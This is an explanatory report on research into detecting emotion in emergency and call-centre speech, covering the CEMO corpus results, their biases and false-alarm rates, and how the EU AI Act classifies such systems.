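Adding the same speaker's previous turn raised the text detector's class-averaged recall from 70.1% to 71.7%, while adding the other speaker's previous turn had almost no effect (70.2%). This makes sense if a person's emotion usually lasts longer than one turn. Adding the speaker's next turn gave 71.5%, but a display that helps an agent during the call would not have that turn yet. Even a longer context of 100 word pieces, about 20 seconds of speech, did not reach 71.7%. The 1.6-point improvement is small and comes from the best of six variants, but none of the six scored below the detector without context.

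Adding context did not improve the speech detector, which reached 75.6% without it and at most 75.4% with it. When the researchers trained the detector on single segments first and added context afterwards, it reached 76.2%, the same score as a comparison model given the extra training without context. Part of the difficulty may be that their computers limited the large speech model to about 6.5 seconds of audio at a time. The researchers suspect that simply joining the context to the segment is too crude.

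In the same paper, the speech detector found 89.5% of angry segments that followed a fearful one, but only 58.7% of those that followed another angry one. The preceding segment could come from either speaker, so many of the angry segments that followed fearful ones may have come from impatient agents replying to frightened callers. If so, the detector may have been responding to something about the agents' voices or telephone line as well as their anger.

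### The 2024 article and thesis

Devillers, Deschamps-Berger and Lamel published another study of the emergency callers in Langages, a French linguistics journal, in 2024. Speech encoders adapted to CEMO classified speech as fear, sadness, positive or neutral with 56.7% accuracy. This was better than older methods based on hand-designed measurements, but far below the 75% reached the year before.

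The change of emotions probably explains much of the drop, because sadness replaces anger and is scarce. Purely sad segments are not listed among the most frequent classes in the 2023 count of callers' speech, so there were at most 116 of them among 17,679 segments, compared with 1,056 in the 2023 anger class. Accuracy may also mean the share of all segments classified correctly instead of class-averaged recall, and those two scores differed by 11 points for the word detector in 2006. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that the encoders had become worse.

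The article also reports tests on segments with mixed emotions, which revealed several difficulties, above all how to account for the interaction between caller and agent. Deschamps-Berger took up the same problem in his doctoral thesis, *Social Emotion Recognition with multimodal deep learning architecture in emergency call centers* (2024), which Devillers and Lamel supervised. According to the abstract in Grafiati's *Tesi sul tema "Reconnaissance des émotions vocales"*, the thesis draws on the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory that people construct emotions. It covers the 2021 and 2023 systems and begins work on detectors that can assign more than one emotion to a segment. The abstract proposes using emotion detection to summarise calls as well as to help dispatchers during them. According to his CV, Deschamps-Berger has since moved to Diabolocom, a Paris company, where he develops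 speech recognition and emotion detection for customer service.

### Natural speech in 2025 and 2026

All the CEMO scores come from models that newer ones have outperformed. A challenge at the 2025 Interspeech conference is a better guide to recent performance. Teams detected eight emotions in podcast recordings, and the organisers ranked the teams by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion. F1 combines recall with precision and is high only when both are high. Precision is the share of the detector's answers for an emotion, such as "fear", that are correct. The test set contained 400 segments of each emotion, so random guessing would score about 0.125.

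*Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the top three teams scored just above 0.41 by combining three systems. Ferreira, Gris and colleagues (2025) reached 0.398 with a different design in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features*. The best team in the preceding challenge scored about 0.35. These scores can't be compared directly with the 79% on CEMO, because the podcast task has twice as many emotions, including contempt and disgust, and its training set has 29,243 neutral segments but only 1,120 fearful ones.

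Two of Devillers's older ideas reappear in this work. In development tests, Feng and colleagues raised the score of their best speech encoder from 0.383 to 0.402 by adding the transcript. They also trained a system to predict the secondary emotions that annotators had heard, which are similar to CEMO's minor labels. This raised the score only from 0.406 to 0.409 and made results slightly worse on the rarer emotions.

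A newer approach is to give a recording to a speech language model, which accepts audio and answers in text, and ask which emotion it contains. *VoxEmo* tested two open-weight models of this kind, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 corpora. Without training for the task, both scored below conventional trained detectors on all 30 corpora where a comparison was possible. Their answers also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On one corpus of acted speech, Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 varied by 49 points between the best and worst prompts. The models did better at reproducing how human listeners divide among several emotions. Both have only about 7 billion parameters, so the results do not show what the largest commercial models of 2026 can do.

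In the same experiments, the researchers asked Qwen2-Audio to transcribe the words before naming the emotion. Its score fell on 22 of the 28 acted corpora, where the actors often speak the same sentences in every emotion, but rose on six of the seven natural ones. Audio Flamingo 3 did worse with transcription on all seven natural corpora, so informative words in a recording do not guarantee that a model will use them well.

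## Judging whether a detector can be trusted and used

A detector that does well on one set of recordings may do badly on another. Devillers's group tested this in 2021 by running the same neural network on recordings of actors from IEMOCAP and of emergency callers from CEMO.

### One network, two corpora

Deschamps-Berger and colleagues built a small network, with about 219,000 adjustable parameters, and trained it only on the labelled recordings. Its input was a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The researchers cut each segment into three-second pieces. One part of the network detected local patterns along the time axis, and another processed the sequence of patterns forwards and backwards. The researchers then combined the predictions for the pieces into one prediction per segment. They always tested the network on speakers absent from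 the training data.

The scores are class-averaged recall in per cent:

| Task | IEMOCAP | CEMO | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four emotions | 63.0 | 45.6 | 25 |
| Negative, positive or neutral | – | 54.4 | 33 |
| Negative or neutral | – | 77.5 | 50 |
| Anger or neutral | 81.1 | 76.9 | 50 |
| Anger or neutral, trained on IEMOCAP only | – | 61.9 | 50 |

Each figure comes from the best run, so all of them are somewhat optimistic.

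A detector trained on the real callers in CEMO can tell their anger from neutral speech almost as well as a detector trained on the actors in IEMOCAP can tell theirs. The gap is about four points, though CEMO also supplied more angry segments (672 against 289), which may have helped. With four emotions, the gap is 17 points. That comparison is less fair because the corpora share the anger and neutral labels but not all four emotions, and the network had only 312 fearful segments from CEMO to learn from, against 3,382 neutral ones.

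When the network was trained on the actors and tested on the callers, it scored 61.9%, or 12 points above chance. That is less than half the 27-point margin it had when trained on callers. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues conclude that a system trained on artificial data is likely to be of limited use in real applications, but they can't tell how much of the loss comes from the change of language and task. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of acting itself, though the loss matters to a call centre considering a detector trained on actors, whatever the cause.

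An earlier experiment rules out two of these explanations. In 2010 Devillers and colleagues trained models of anger, positive emotion and neutral speech on one French call-centre corpus and tested them on another, then swapped the two. One corpus contained complaints about a service and the other medical emergencies. All the speakers were real callers speaking French on the telephone, so neither acting nor language could explain a loss of accuracy between the corpora. That leaves the question of whether a customer angry with a company sounds like a caller angry with a dispatcher. Isolating the effect of acting would require acted and real calls in the same language about the same kind of problem. The simulated French dispatch calls in Simsamu would be a reasonable place to start if they had suitable emotion labels.

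### From 45.6% to 75%

Two years later, the group's voice detectors scored about 75% on four emotions from CEMO. Some of the 30-point rise is real progress from pretrained encoders, but the researchers had also changed the test.

Balancing the four classes gives the detector 1,056 fearful segments, more than three times as many as in 2021, though it doesn't directly raise class-averaged recall. The 2021 network was trained on repeated copies of the rarer segments, which added no new voices.

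For Fear and Neutral, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues kept segments on which the annotators agreed, while trying to include many different speakers. The corpus has more than 7,000 caller segments with each of these labels, so they kept about one in seven. Segments on which two trained listeners disagree are likely to be hard for a detector too, but it would still have to classify them in a real call.

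The Anger class is the most doubtful. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues counted only 417 purely angry caller segments in the whole corpus, so at least 639 of the 1,056 angry segments in the test, about 60%, must come from agents. Only six agents have any angry segments. The kinds of anger the researchers took from agents, annoyance and impatience, also make up over 85% of the callers' anger, but that does not remove the bias they acknowledge.

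The detector may therefore score well on anger partly by recognising agents, as its results after fearful segments already suggested. Using different speakers for training and testing doesn't prevent this, because different agents use the same equipment and ask the same questions. Scoring angry callers and angry agents separately would show how serious the problem is.

Detectors may also be using segment length as a shortcut. Positive segments average 1.1 seconds, while the other three classes average between 2.2 and 2.9, so a very short segment is probably positive, whatever the voice sounds like. The detectors also recognised the positive class best. Running the 2021 network on the 2023 segments would be a simple way to check whether any improvement comes from better methods or easier data.

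### How many alarms would be right

Class-averaged recall also hides a problem that appears once the detector is in use. Suppose a display raises an alarm whenever the detector finds negative emotion, and that the detector is right on 77.5% of negative segments and 77.5% of neutral ones, matching its 2021 class-averaged score. The overall share of correct answers was also 77.5%, which fits the assumption of equal accuracy but doesn't confirm it, because the two scores would also match if the test had similar numbers of each kind of segment.

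If *p* is the share of negative segments, *r* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the share of neutral segments that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *r* is 0.775 and *f* is 0.225. For 1,000 segments this gives:

| Negative segments | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 78 | 203 | 28% |
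| 300 (30%) | 233 | 158 | 60% |
| 500 (50%) | 388 | 113 | 78% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. But when negative speech is rare, even a modest error rate on the many neutral segments produces more false alarms than correct ones.

The first two rows match the shares of emotional speech that Deschamps-Berger and colleagues quote for banking calls (10%) and emergency calls (30%). Those shares include positive emotions, so the share of negative speech would be lower and the alarms less reliable. However, fear and anger make up 44% of callers' segments in the 2023 count of CEMO, which would put an emergency display between the second and third rows. Whether an agent could believe most of the alarms therefore depends on which CEMO count is right.

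An emergency dialogue averages 48 turns. If the caller speaks half of them and stays calm throughout, the detector would raise about five false alarms (24 turns × a false-alarm rate of 0.225 per turn). Designers can make it more cautious, for example by requiring two alarms in a row, but it would then miss more callers who are briefly frightened.

### Sounding afraid and being afraid

All these figures measure how well a detector matches the annotators' labels, and it could match them perfectly and still be wrong about what the caller feels. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on emotional expressions, mainly facial ones, and concluded that they are not a reliable guide to what a person feels. Angry people often don't scowl, for example, and a scowl can be a sign of concentration. The same emotion can also look different from one person or situation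 to another.

Findings about faces don't automatically apply to voices, because speech also contains words. A caller saying "I'm scared" is much better evidence of fear than a raised eyebrow is. But vocal expression varies between people too, as with the stock-exchange client whose pitch range narrowed when he sounded afraid.

The group can fairly defend its research by saying that it never set out to detect feelings. Its annotators label expressed emotion, so a detector trained on CEMO estimates whether a listener would hear fear. That is a modest claim that researchers can test. Dispatchers make the same judgement, since they have only the voice to go on.

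Testing a detector against listeners' labels is not enough when the product is sold as detecting how the caller actually feels. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* describes a hypothetical customer who calls the bank about an unfamiliar transaction, speaking fast in a shaky voice. The software flags the customer as "frustrated", sends the call to the customer-retention team, and prompts the agent to calm things down. The customer may instead be afraid of having been robbed. Listeners might also hear frustration, and a test against their labels would then count the software as correct.

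A vendor who wants to make the stronger claim needs to check it against something other than listeners' labels. One possibility is to ask callers after the call what they felt, much as Aubergé's participants labelled their own recordings. These reports are also imperfect, since people forget or prefer not to admit that they panicked, but they would at least be evidence of the caller's own emotion.

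Emotion detection systems calculate probabilities from measurable signals, but it is easy to slip into saying that they pick up our inner states. *Quand les machines apprennent à lire nos émotions* (De Sainte Maresville, 2026) introduces them that way before giving the accurate description.

Some products change the voice as well as labelling its emotion. Guerouaou (2026), in *Technologies IAffectives*, discusses software from the Japanese company SoftBank that detects anger in a customer's voice and softens the voice before the call-centre worker hears it. The software has been on sale in Japan since March 2026 and is meant to protect staff from harassment by customers, which nearly 47% of service workers reported in a recent Japanese union survey. But the developers trained the anger detector on actors, and the 2021 experiment gives some reason to worry about that. If the software makes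 a mistake, the worker may not notice, because they don't hear the original voice.

### A display for emergency agents

The display Devillers's group proposes is less drastic, because the agent would still hear the caller and make the decision, and could ignore an alarm if the caller sounded calm.

This makes errors less dangerous, but it's unclear what the display adds. In the group's early work, human listeners told anger from fear better than the detector did, and the agent is already listening. Emotion is also a poor indicator of urgency. A caller may panic over a minor injury or describe a heart attack in a level voice, and many callers are not the patient. The display might still help a tired agent, or a supervisor following several calls at once. Recall scores don't measure this, so a trial would have to compare agents' decisions with and without the display, including what they do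 after a false alarm.

Devillers has been fairly cautious about such systems. In the 2021 paper, she and her co-authors call the results on real callers promising, but compare the poor transfer from IEMOCAP with speech recognition, where systems trained on people reading aloud had similar trouble with spontaneous talk. Her most recent public warning was about the rapid development of AI in general, not emotion detectors specifically. Jourdin (2026), in *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »*, quotes her as saying on 4 December 2026 that without safeguards we are heading for major risks.

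### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats emotion recognition differently depending on whose emotions a system infers. *Recital 18*, DATUREX's copy of the official text, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it would cover a detector for CEMO's Fear class but not one for its Pain class. It also excludes detecting a raised voice or a whisper, unless someone uses that to infer an emotion (DATUREX, 2024). A display could therefore show "raised voice" more freely than "anger". Whether the emotion is expressed or felt probably makes no legal difference, because a display that shows "fear" identifies an emotion either way.

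The strictest rule, Article 5 of the Act, bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education. EU lawmakers justified the ban by citing the imbalance of power in those settings and the intrusiveness of the systems (recital 44, in DATUREX 2024). They exempted only systems sold "strictly" for medical or safety reasons, such as therapy. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur gives an example close to Devillers's subject: call centres that use voice recognition to track emotions such as anger in their employees.

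Customers have less protection, because the ban does not cover a call centre that monitors its customers' emotions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The law firm CMS reaches the same conclusion in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* and notes that the ban also leaves out systems that infer emotions from written text alone. But emotion recognition outside the ban can count as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements before selling them.

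Whether a detector can be trusted matters to many companies. More than 10% of German call centres analyse customers' voices for emotion in real time, according to *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2509260058*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register. The figure comes from a party to the debate, so it is best treated as rough.

Both sets of rules apply when one piece of software analyses the whole call, which UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* describes as typical of modern contact centres. The analysis is high-risk when applied to the customer and illegal when applied to the agent. To comply, a centre would have to separate the two voices reliably and produce no emotion labels for its own staff. The group's 2023 detector learned anger largely from agents, which makes it an awkward starting point for such a product, even one that analyses only callers.

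Under Annex III of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system is high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch help or prioritise its dispatch. A display that only shows the caller's emotion might fall outside this rule, but it would still be an emotion recognition system. If the centre used the emotion to rank calls, the rules for emergency calls and for emotion recognition would both apply.

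The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, so articles that give August 2026 as their starting date are out of date. These are the dates now in force:

| Use | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring employees' emotions from their voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring customers' or callers' emotions from their voices | High-risk | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
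| Classifying emergency calls or setting dispatch priority | High-risk | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in service before the rules apply | Must comply even if unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Act's general transparency obligations were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026. How to classify borderline systems is less settled, and the European Commission was still collecting comments on its draft guidance in July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

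According to the European Union, the high-risk requirements address bias, poor accuracy and lack of transparency, among other risks. To sell the emergency display, a company would therefore have to deal with the agents' speech in the Anger class and with the false alarms. The Paris emergency line belongs to a public hospital system, so the 2030 deadline would probably apply to a display that entered service there before December 2027. A display introduced later would have to comply from the start.
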